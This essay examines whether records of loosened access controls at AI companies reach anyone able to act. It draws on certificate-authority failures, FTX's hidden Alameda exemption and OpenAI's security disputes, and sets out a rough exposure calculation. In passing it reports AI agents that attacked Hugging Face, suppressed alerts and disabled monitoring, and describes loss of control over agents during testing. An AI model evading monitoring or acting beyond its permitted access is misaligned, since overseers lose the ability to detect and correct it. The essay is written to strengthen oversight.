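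The first certificate had been public for 18 months before anyone raised the alarm. Cloudflare was the obvious party to notice, since it operates certificate logs itself and runs a monitor that warns its customers about unauthorised certificates. It gives three reasons why it missed the ones for its own address:

- Its alert system didn't cover certificates for numerical addresses.
- It has so many names and certificates that staff couldn't keep up with manual reviews, and it hadn't built good enough filters.
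- Because the alerts were so noisy, it hadn't switched them on for all its domains.

An AI company's auditor would have far fewer entries to read, but she could easily face the first problem. Her software might flag every person who gains access to a model without safeguards but miss an AI agent that gains the same access.

Fina had missed its own warnings too. According to Cloudflare's timeline, it revoked five of the 12 certificates within 35 minutes of issuing them, so somebody at Fina seems to have spotted at least some of the mistakes. Yet it kept making them, and one of the later certificates stayed valid for more than three months. If Fina had been required to report the first mistake to an outsider, it might have fixed the underlying problem in February 2024.

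Somebody finally raised the matter on Hacker News, a technology forum, on 1 September 2025. Over the next two days, Cloudflare received two reports through its official channel for reporting security problems and misjudged both. On the morning of 3 September, its staff noticed a message on a public mailing list, and Cloudflare declared an incident 69 minutes later. Microsoft, whose list of trusted authorities included Fina, was blocking the certificates by that evening, and Fina revoked the last of them the next morning.

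That same day, Zhang (2025) set out the case in *Incident Report*, a post of about a page on Mozilla's forum. Zhang quoted an industry-wide rule requiring an authority to confirm that the applicant controls an address, and a similar rule in Fina's own policy. Zhang didn't need access to Fina's offices or knowledge of its motives to show that Fina had apparently broken both rules.

Mozilla replied that Firefox had never trusted Fina. Chrome, Android and Apple had never trusted it by default either. This limited the damage, but it may also help explain why nobody had been looking, since the people who watch certificate authorities for those companies had little reason to study this one. By the end of the next day, forum readers had also found a suspicious certificate for 2.2.2.2, an address assigned to the software company Oracle, and several certificates for private network addresses or badly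 formed names.

### Alameda's exemption at FTX

FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also owned Alameda Research, a trading firm that traded on the exchange. FTX automatically sold off the holdings of ordinary customers who lost too much borrowed money, but its engineers changed the software to exempt Alameda.

FTX made the first change around 1 August 2019, when it added a setting called "allow_negative" that let an account withdraw money it didn't have. Citation Needed's *The FTX trial, day four* reports the testimony of Gary Wang, FTX's former chief technology officer, that Bankman-Fried had asked him and the engineer Nishad Singh to add the setting, and that only Alameda's accounts ever had it. Wang also said that Bankman-Fried kept asking for a higher credit limit for Alameda, which rose from a few million dollars to $1 billion and finally to around $65 billion.

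On 31 July 2019, Bankman-Fried tweeted that Alameda's account was "just like everyone else's". Fortune (2023) reports that Wang authorised the code change the same day.

FTX's code history recorded who had made each change and when. In 2020, Singh exempted Alameda from automatic sales and added a comment warning other engineers to "be extra careful not to liquidate" its positions. *How a secret software change allowed FTX to use client money* (2022), a Reuters story published by Cyprus Mail, quotes the comment from the code.

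Singh had reason to write this down plainly, because the exemption had to work and another engineer might have broken it by accident. Similarly, the administrator at the hypothetical company can enter any reason he likes on the ticket, but the new settings have to give three people access without a second approver, or the chief executive will complain.

Reading the code would also have exposed a fake number on FTX's website, the advertised balance of an insurance fund that was supposed to cover losses from trades that went badly wrong. Singh's code increased the balance by multiplying the day's trading volume by a random number of around 7,500 and dividing by a billion. Wang testified that the real fund was smaller. Customers couldn't have discovered this by checking the website every day, because the published figure changed in a way that looked realistic.

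Three former executives told Reuters that only Bankman-Fried, Singh and a few other senior people knew about Alameda's exemption. The dashboard that staff used to track customers' money also left out Alameda's withdrawals.

In May 2022, employees of LedgerX, a US company that FTX had bought the year before, found the special treatment of Alameda in the code. PYMNTS's *FTX Workers Knew of Alameda ‘Backdoor’ Long Before Collapse*, which relays a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that Jim Outen told Julie Schoening, LedgerX's chief risk officer, about it. She answered that the rules were less rigid because FTX was based in the Bahamas, but added that "we should clean up this sort of stuff". FTX's customers heard nothing about it. The company later fired Schoening, and accounts of the reason conflict.

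FTX collapsed in November 2022, more than three years after the first change and six months after Outen's message. In December, US prosecutors and two regulators brought charges. Wang and Singh later pleaded guilty, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried in November 2023 after seeing parts of the code history. The record was very useful for punishing the people responsible, but it did not protect customers because nobody independent read it while their money was still there.

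At the trial, the defence offered an innocent explanation for the setting. Alameda converted customers' dollars into stablecoins, which are digital tokens meant to hold a steady value, and needed to borrow from FTX briefly while it did so. This could explain why Alameda needed some credit, but not why it needed $65 billion. Similarly, an overnight test might justify the chief executive's exception for three people until the morning, but not indefinitely.

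Even a perfect log of the code would have left out much of what happened. According to Reuters' account of the Securities and Exchange Commission's complaint, customers paid over $8 billion into bank accounts that Alameda secretly controlled. FTX tracked this debt in an internal account that wasn't linked to Alameda, so Alameda's access to the money didn't depend on the exemption. Wang also testified that Alameda took over some of FTX's largest losses because investors could see FTX's finances but not Alameda's. An AI company could similarly move a model to an affiliate that doesn't give its access log to any auditor.

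### The emails at OpenAI

Some months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to warn that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees say that OpenAI didn't add any security protocols. This account comes from The New York Times and appears in Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026).

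The executives declined to tighten the rules and, as far as the story reveals, nobody loosened any, so even a complete log of access changes would have no entry for the decision. A company could fill this gap by also logging requests for stricter controls, along with the answer and the name of the person who gave it. If the administrator at the hypothetical company had asked for an expiry date on the exception and the head of security had refused, an auditor would want to know.

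The emails are a record of sorts, but they went to the people whose decision they criticised. Outsiders learned about the exchange on 29 September 2026, more than two months after the attack, because the newspaper had seen the messages and the employees were willing to talk without authorisation. This kind of disclosure is unreliable, particularly since OpenAI fired three other employees the following month in the dispute over contact with evaluators.

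DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a longer version of the same story, reports that an OpenAI spokesperson said the company takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. Independent security researchers told the newspaper that OpenAI at first disregarded their reports of bugs that let them read employees' internal communications. OpenAI says it acted immediately on flaws that such researchers raised.

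The story's effect is unclear because OpenAI had already paused some training and tightened its controls in response to the incidents themselves. The emails can't show that better monitoring would have prevented the attack, but they make it harder for the executives to claim that nobody had warned them.

### Why some readers acted and others didn't

The delays in this table run from the change, or from the oldest known example of it, until somebody made it public.

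| Case | What changed | Record | Who made it public | Delay | Who acted | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symantec, google.com | staff issued a certificate that Google hadn't requested | public logs | Google | 4 days | Google | Symantec had to log all its certificates |
| Symantec, CrossCert | a partner's staff overrode warnings | internal override logs | a post on Mozilla's forum | up to 7 years | Google, Mozilla and other browser makers | Symantec sold its certificate business |
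| 1.1.1.1 | Fina issued 12 certificates without permission | public logs | a post on Hacker News | 18 months | Microsoft and Fina | certificates blocked and revoked within three days |
| FTX | engineers exempted Alameda from limits | code history | regulators, prosecutors and the press | over 3 years | regulators and prosecutors | convictions, after customers had lost money |
| OpenAI | executives declined to add monitoring | emails | The New York Times | months | unclear | unclear |

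The google.com certificate and the ones for 1.1.1.1 were in the same kind of public log, so a public record wasn't enough to produce quick action. Google and Cloudflare also had the same motive to look, since each was protecting its own address. The difference was that Google was watching for its own name, while Cloudflare's alerts had a gap that nobody had noticed. An interest in finding problems therefore can't replace a duty to read every entry. Someone with that duty has to notice when the alerts are missing something, or at least can't assume that it's another person's job.

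A clear rule also makes it much easier for a reader to act. An authority has to check that an applicant controls an address, so Zhang could accuse Fina on the basis of a few public certificates. Schoening, by contrast, seems to have thought different rules applied offshore. The OpenAI employees believed the monitoring was inadequate, but the reports mention no fixed standard that they could have accused the executives of breaking. If a reader has to win an argument about what is reasonable before anyone will respond, a determined executive can usually prolong it. A fixed limit, such as a 14-day expiry on every exception, avoids that argument because the auditor only has to check the date.

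The reader also needs a sanction that she can use herself. Google could change what Chrome accepted. Cloudflare could only ask Fina and Microsoft for help, although Microsoft gave it within hours. Outen could tell his boss, and she could tell hers, but the head of the company had ordered the change. A sanction becomes more credible after somebody has used it. As Cloudflare notes, Chrome and Mozilla later decided to stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, another large authority. Other authorities presumably paid attention.

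Mozilla's treatment of Symantec's 2015 audits does not fit this explanation well. Mozilla decided which certificate authorities Firefox trusted, the rules were clear, and it could have threatened to withdraw trust. It may have held back because the findings arrived in a routine yearly report alongside the company's promised remedies, and because the only sanction discussed was drastic. Smaller penalties, agreed in advance for particular findings, might have made it easier to respond.

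## Who would see the record and what they could do

Even if the hypothetical company perfectly logged the chief executive's exception, someone with the power to respond would still have to read the entry. The table shows how various readers might learn of the exception today if the company didn't automatically send log entries to anyone.

| Reader | When they might learn of it | Strongest response | What might hold them back |
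|---|---|---|---|
| Board or safety committee | at a meeting, if managers mention it | dismiss the chief executive | loyalty to her, or her control of votes |
| Staff | the same day | refuse to help, or tell an outsider | fear of losing their jobs |
| Auditors and evaluators | within days or after more than a year, depending on their access | publish an adverse finding | fear of losing the client or the access |
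| Investors | when it becomes public | sell their shares, or sue over misleading statements | too few votes |
| Customers | when it becomes public | buy from a rival | dependence on the model |
| Insurers | at the next renewal, if they ask | refuse cover | little money at stake in the worst cases |
| State attorneys general | after a leak, a complaint or an incident | sue for penalties and a court order | slow procedures and missing records |
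| EU AI Office | if it asks for the right records | fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover | no changed document to prompt a question |
| US federal bodies | after a leak or an incident | investigate under consumer or securities law | political control |
| Press | when a source talks | publish | lack of proof |

Apart from staff and the best-placed evaluators, all of these readers depend on someone else to tell them or on knowing what to ask.

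### Boards and the people who elect them

A board can usually dismiss the chief executive, but it hears about most of the company's business from managers who report to her. Whether the directors would dismiss her also depends on who elects them.

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq in November 2026. The Tech Portal reports that its seven co-founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the vote, so public shareholders can't outvote them. But the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, so the founders don't choose most of the board. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* describes the Trust as five trustees with no financial interest in the company, who can generally also remove those four directors.

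If the hypothetical company had this structure, four directors could outvote the other three and order the exception closed, even if every founder supported the chief executive. But the blogger thezvi, who read Anthropic's filing closely, concludes that the founders can overrule the Trust if they have the employees' support. He also thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees of that kind might need an auditor to explain why the loss of a second approver matters. The reported terms don't give them a copy of the access log.

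The founders' voting control can end, but the process takes about a year and a half. If, for 90 days in a row, fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds their share, a 450-day transition begins, after which the share is cancelled.

OpenAI has a different weakness, the overlap between its company board and the board of the nonprofit foundation that controls it. Nine of the foundation's 11 directors sit on both, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review by campaigners, so a director may have to judge for the foundation a decision that she helped make at the company. The two exceptions are Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano. The foundation appointed Christiano on 9 September 2026. OpenAI had promised California a second foundation-only director within a year, as part of the agreement that let it restructure in October 2025.

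The same agreement requires OpenAI to give the foundation's safety committee enough staff and resources. Another group of critics has questioned whether a handful of part-time directors can do the committee's work. But the directors could read a few notices a month about weakened access rules if the company sent them.

The agreement gives California some continuing influence over the foundation. In May 2026, a coalition of more than 50 organisations asked the state's attorney general to revisit it, citing evidence from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI (Economic Security Project, 2026). If he can reopen the terms of the company's restructuring, he has more influence than a $1 million fine would give him.

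### Investors, customers and insurers

Public investors in Anthropic can sell their shares, and they can sue if the company has misled them. But a suit would have to be about something the company told them, and it probably never told them how many people must approve the use of an unreleased model. Google and Amazon, which are among the largest investors, each own more than $100 billion of Anthropic, but their shares mostly carry no vote.

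Customers have more direct leverage when they act together. More than 1,900 of them paid Anthropic at least $1 million each in the year to September 2026, but one that spent $10 million provided only about 0.03% of the company's revenue. The cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, by contrast, accounted for about 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. Any of the three could make a rule on access changes a condition of selling Anthropic's models. Amazon and Google might be reluctant to stop selling the models, though, because that could reduce the value of their own investments in Anthropic.

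An insurer can ask about access controls before it agrees to cover a company, and a false answer may allow it to refuse a later claim. That would give the head of security a selfish reason to record exceptions accurately. But insurers care most about losses they would have to pay for, and Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident might cause damage too large for the company to insure. Insurers therefore have the least financial reason to prevent the worst things three people could do with an unsafeguarded model.

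### What state attorneys general can find out

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident on 21 July 2026, and on 4 August a coalition of state attorneys general wrote to the company to demand answers. The coalition included 15 states, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office). The letter relied partly on press coverage, quoting a report that monitoring systems "had been disconnected" in some earlier tests (State attorneys general, 2026).

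Alabama announced a subpoena on 24 August, for reasons given in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026). California opened a formal investigation in September, served a subpoena at the end of that month and sued on 16 November, nearly four months after OpenAI's disclosure. Another company had noticed this attack and made it public, whereas the chief executive's exception might never produce a victim who complains.

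A subpoena can reach much further than a published framework. The Alabama subpoena defines a communication as any expression of words or information, "regardless of form, format, or kind", so a state could ask for the access log and the messages behind an entry. Getting the company to hand them over is harder. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

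OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general, that its response to the incident was transparent, and that the suit singles it out over a problem at every major AI lab. No court has ruled on any of this. If an auditor or another outside party held a full copy of the access log, the state could demand that copy instead of relying entirely on the company.

A copy would also help if the company's own records were damaged. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) notes that the complaint cites an October report in which OpenAI said agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

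California is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to International Business Times' *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. A court might count violations differently and reach a much larger total. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and a judge to order changes in how the company works. Such an order could include access controls, and a chief executive who defied it would risk contempt of court.

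California had financial reasons not to sue OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that AI companies attracted $366 billion in venture capital to California in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this money helped turn a state budget deficit into a surplus. The attorney general sued anyway, but only after an incident that had been in the news for months.

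A state can also sue a company's leader personally. The Florida Attorney General's Office has sued both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over alleged harm to children and other users. That case is not about access policies, but a personal lawsuit may worry a chief executive more than a penalty the company would pay.

Private lawsuits can also reveal records, though often years late. In Musk's suit, documents exchanged before trial revealed details of OpenAI leaders' stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI. OpenAI also faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* mentions that suit among the growing legal risks for developers.

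### What happened to the Midas Project's complaints

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the first complaint, which concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026. OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said OpenAI's own framework therefore required special safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that the company hadn't put them in place.

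OpenAI replied that only a model that could also work independently for long periods needed the extra safeguards, and it believed this one couldn't. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and found them unambiguous. If OpenAI could settle such a dispute by explaining afterwards what its rule had meant, the legal duty to follow the rule would be weak.

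The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

In September, the Midas Project alleged at least three violations. Nolan and Forlini (2026) explain in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, promises to assign each new model a tier in four categories of risk. OpenAI had since released several models without publishing any tiers. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under its older Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says doesn't cover the risk of losing control of a model. OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied.

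By mid-November 2026, California had announced no action on either complaint, though the state may be investigating in private. Only the attorney general can sue for SB 53's penalties, so the Midas Project cannot take the matter to court under that law itself. The suit over Hugging Face claims unfair competition and public nuisance, with no separate claim under SB 53. But the unfair competition law covers unlawful business practices, so a breach of another statute can matter in such a case.

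The Midas Project made its first accusation within about a week of the model's release, and its second within two weeks of Astra's. A small nonprofit could act this quickly because both the promise and the evidence were public. But nine months after the first complaint, nobody outside the attorney general's office knew whether he agreed with it, and reading the documents faster would not have changed that.

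Critics may also worry about retaliation. OpenAI subpoenaed Encode, which helped draft SB 53, for information about its funders and any contact with Musk. The Decoder reports that Calvin saw this as intimidation, and that OpenAI denied it, saying it needed to preserve evidence for its legal dispute with Musk. Whatever the motive, a small organisation that receives a subpoena has to spend time and money on lawyers.

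### Federal bodies and the EU

The White House accord of September 2026 had no announced enforcement mechanism. President Trump called it "morally binding" and said that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with bad actors. Gestión's *Seguridad de la IA en EE.UU. bajo la lupa*, which relays a November Associated Press report, adds that the administration still hadn't explained how it would check whether the companies kept their promises.

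The obvious federal body to check the record would be the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a Commerce Department unit that tests new AI models. It has lost much of its independence in 2026. In April, the White House forced out a new director within days. In June, officials told CAISSI to stop publishing its assessments while the administration carried out an executive order on AI, according to people quoted in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of CAISSI's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to two presidential advisers.

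The following month, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* says critics fear the administration could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

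One of the two advisers, Michael Kratsios, complained in a July 2025 speech that the previous administration had turned the centre's parent agency into "a safety model evaluation agency" (reported in FedScoop's *Kratsios*). He wanted it to return to standards and measurement. An AI company that sent this centre a notice about its chief executive couldn't be sure anyone would be free to act on it, or even mention it.

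The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has shown more interest. On 14 October, it demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards. It could use them to challenge a misleading public statement about who can use a model, but it would first have to know the statement was misleading.

The EU's AI Office is outside the White House's control and has larger fines available than the states do. It can also ask developers for information. EU law allows the European Commission to restrict a model's sale, though this has little direct effect on a model the company hasn't released. The AI Office might find the exception if it asked for a list of everyone who could run an unreleased model without safeguards.

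### A rough calculation

The chance that a secret loosening of an access policy is discovered and has consequences can be written as a product of conditional probabilities. The version below replaces two of the original five conditions, that someone checks the entry and that someone reports it, with the single condition that a person with power reads the record in time. All the numbers are invented.

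- The enforcement point records the change: 0.9
- The log is complete, given that: 0.8
- Someone with power reads the entry in time, given both: 0.3
- That person acts effectively, given all three: 0.3

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0648, or about 6%

| What improves | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.3 | 6% |
| the log becomes perfect | 1 × 1 × 0.3 × 0.3 | 9% |
| reading and acting become twice as likely | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 26% |
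| both | 1 × 1 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 36% |

The comparison is slightly biased against the log, because its numbers started high and had less room to improve. Doubling the chance that a board or regulator acts may also be far harder than fixing software. But the low numbers for reading and acting seem reasonable given Symantec's unread override logs and California's silence on the Midas Project's complaints.

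The four numbers also affect each other. A director who receives a signed entry showing the rule before and after the change can act with more confidence than one who has heard a rumour, so a better log should raise the last number as well. The auditor would also get more chances to notice the chief executive's exception if she had to extend it every two weeks, though an auditor who had accepted the first extension might well accept later ones.

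The largest omission is deterrence. Suppose that the chief executive expects to gain a benefit B from the exception and to pay a cost C if it comes to light and someone acts. If she weighs nothing else, she holds back when

p × C > B

where p is the chance of exposure with consequences. At p = 6%, the cost has to be more than 15 times the benefit. At 26%, about four times is enough. What matters is the p she believes in, so an auditor who visibly questions small exceptions may deter a larger one that she would have missed.

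The calculation also includes only one reader. If three readers each had a 9% chance of reading the entry in time and acting on it, and were independent of each other, the chance that at least one did so would be 1 − 0.91³, or about 25%. With the original log, the overall chance would be 0.72 × 0.25, or about 18%.

Real readers are rarely so independent. The state attorneys general quoted press reports, the press relied on people at OpenAI, and a board may rely on the same managers as the auditor. Suppose that in four cases out of five, something keeps all three readers from acting, such as a claim that the matter is too secret to discuss. In the fifth, each has a 45% chance of acting. Each reader's average chance of acting is still 9%, but the overall chance falls from 18% to 12%. A fourth reader who gets her information from the same head of security would add almost nothing to it.

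### Whether exposure comes too late

Exposure can prevent harm only if people discover the change and respond before the leader can do something irreversible. Critics of relying on records can reasonably say that the response will often come too late. Copying a model's weights might take hours. The kind of power grab that Davidson and colleagues describe would presumably take longer, but if it took two months, a yearly audit or a lawsuit filed in the fourth month would be useless.

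Some readers could act much faster. If the enforcement point notified a director within an hour and the board could meet in two days, the board would have most of the two months left to end the exception. The board would still be too late to stop a copy made on the first night.

A leader who expects to be beyond punishment soon has little reason to fear fines or lawsuits, and the threat of exposure might even make her act sooner. These penalties are therefore least effective at deterring the person who would do the most damage.

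Defenders of records can answer that the chief executive needs other people's help. The head of security has to approve the exception, the administrator has to change the settings, and three people have to use the model. They have much less to gain than she does, and a permanent record would contain their names. If each of the five had a 20% chance of refusing for that reason, independently of the others, the chance that at least one refused would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Even if each had only a 5% chance, it would be about 23%.

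The chief executive will try to choose people who won't refuse, and she can replace an administrator who does. But each replacement takes time and leaves another person who knows that something is wrong. Someone who has refused an order may also be more willing to talk to an investigator. The California Attorney General's Office announced the OpenAI suit in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) and has asked anyone with relevant information to get in touch, so an employee wouldn't have to find a journalist first.

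This answer is fairly convincing while people still carry out the chief executive's orders. It will get weaker if AI agents take over approving requests and changing settings, because an agent has no career to lose and no reason to fear prosecution. A company could train its agents to refuse unlogged changes, but the chief executive might be able to have them retrained. The best time to set up records and notices is therefore before agents take over this work, while a leader who wants to abandon them still has to persuade several people to help her.

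The timing problem is less serious for most exceptions, because they aren't part of a plot. If the chief executive only wanted an overnight test and then forgot about the three accounts, a director's question two weeks later would come soon enough.

### One regulator or several recipients

A company could send its notices about weakened access rules to a single regulator. The regulator would build up expertise, its officials would know that the job was theirs, and fewer copies of sensitive information would exist. If each recipient independently had a 2% chance per year of leaking the notices or losing them to a hacker, using three recipients instead of one would raise the yearly risk from 2% to about 6%.

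But relying on one recipient creates a single point of failure. The federal centre could publish its assessments in May 2026 but not in June, because of a decision by officials above it. If the same had happened to the only body receiving access notices, the companies would have gone on sending them, and the public would have had no reason to think anything had changed.

When several recipients get the same notice, none of them can suppress it alone. Each also knows the others have it, so an auditor who ignored an alarming entry would have to expect a director to ask about it. The states' response to the Hugging Face incident was similar in some ways. Alabama served its subpoena before California announced a formal investigation, and both states acted despite federal inaction.

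When several recipients see the record, each may assume another is dealing with a problem it shows. For 18 months, Cloudflare missed the certificates for its own address, even though anyone could see them in public logs. Recipients could also ask the company the same questions in slightly different forms, or give it conflicting instructions.

A reasonable compromise is to give one recipient the duty to respond and the others the means to notice if she doesn't. For example:

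1. The enforcement point sends the full notice to the auditor and to one director at the same moment.
2. A state regulator receives only a commitment to the notice.
3. The auditor has five days to accept the exception in writing or object to it.
4. If she does neither, or if the company ignores her objection, the director and the regulator automatically receive an alert. The regulator can then demand the full notice and check it against the commitment.

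The recipients should depend on different people for their positions. Three recipients might be little better than one if the chief executive chose the auditor and the director, and a governor who depended on the company's taxes chose the regulator. At Anthropic, the director could be one of the four that the Trust elects, and at OpenAI, one of the two who serve only on the foundation's board.
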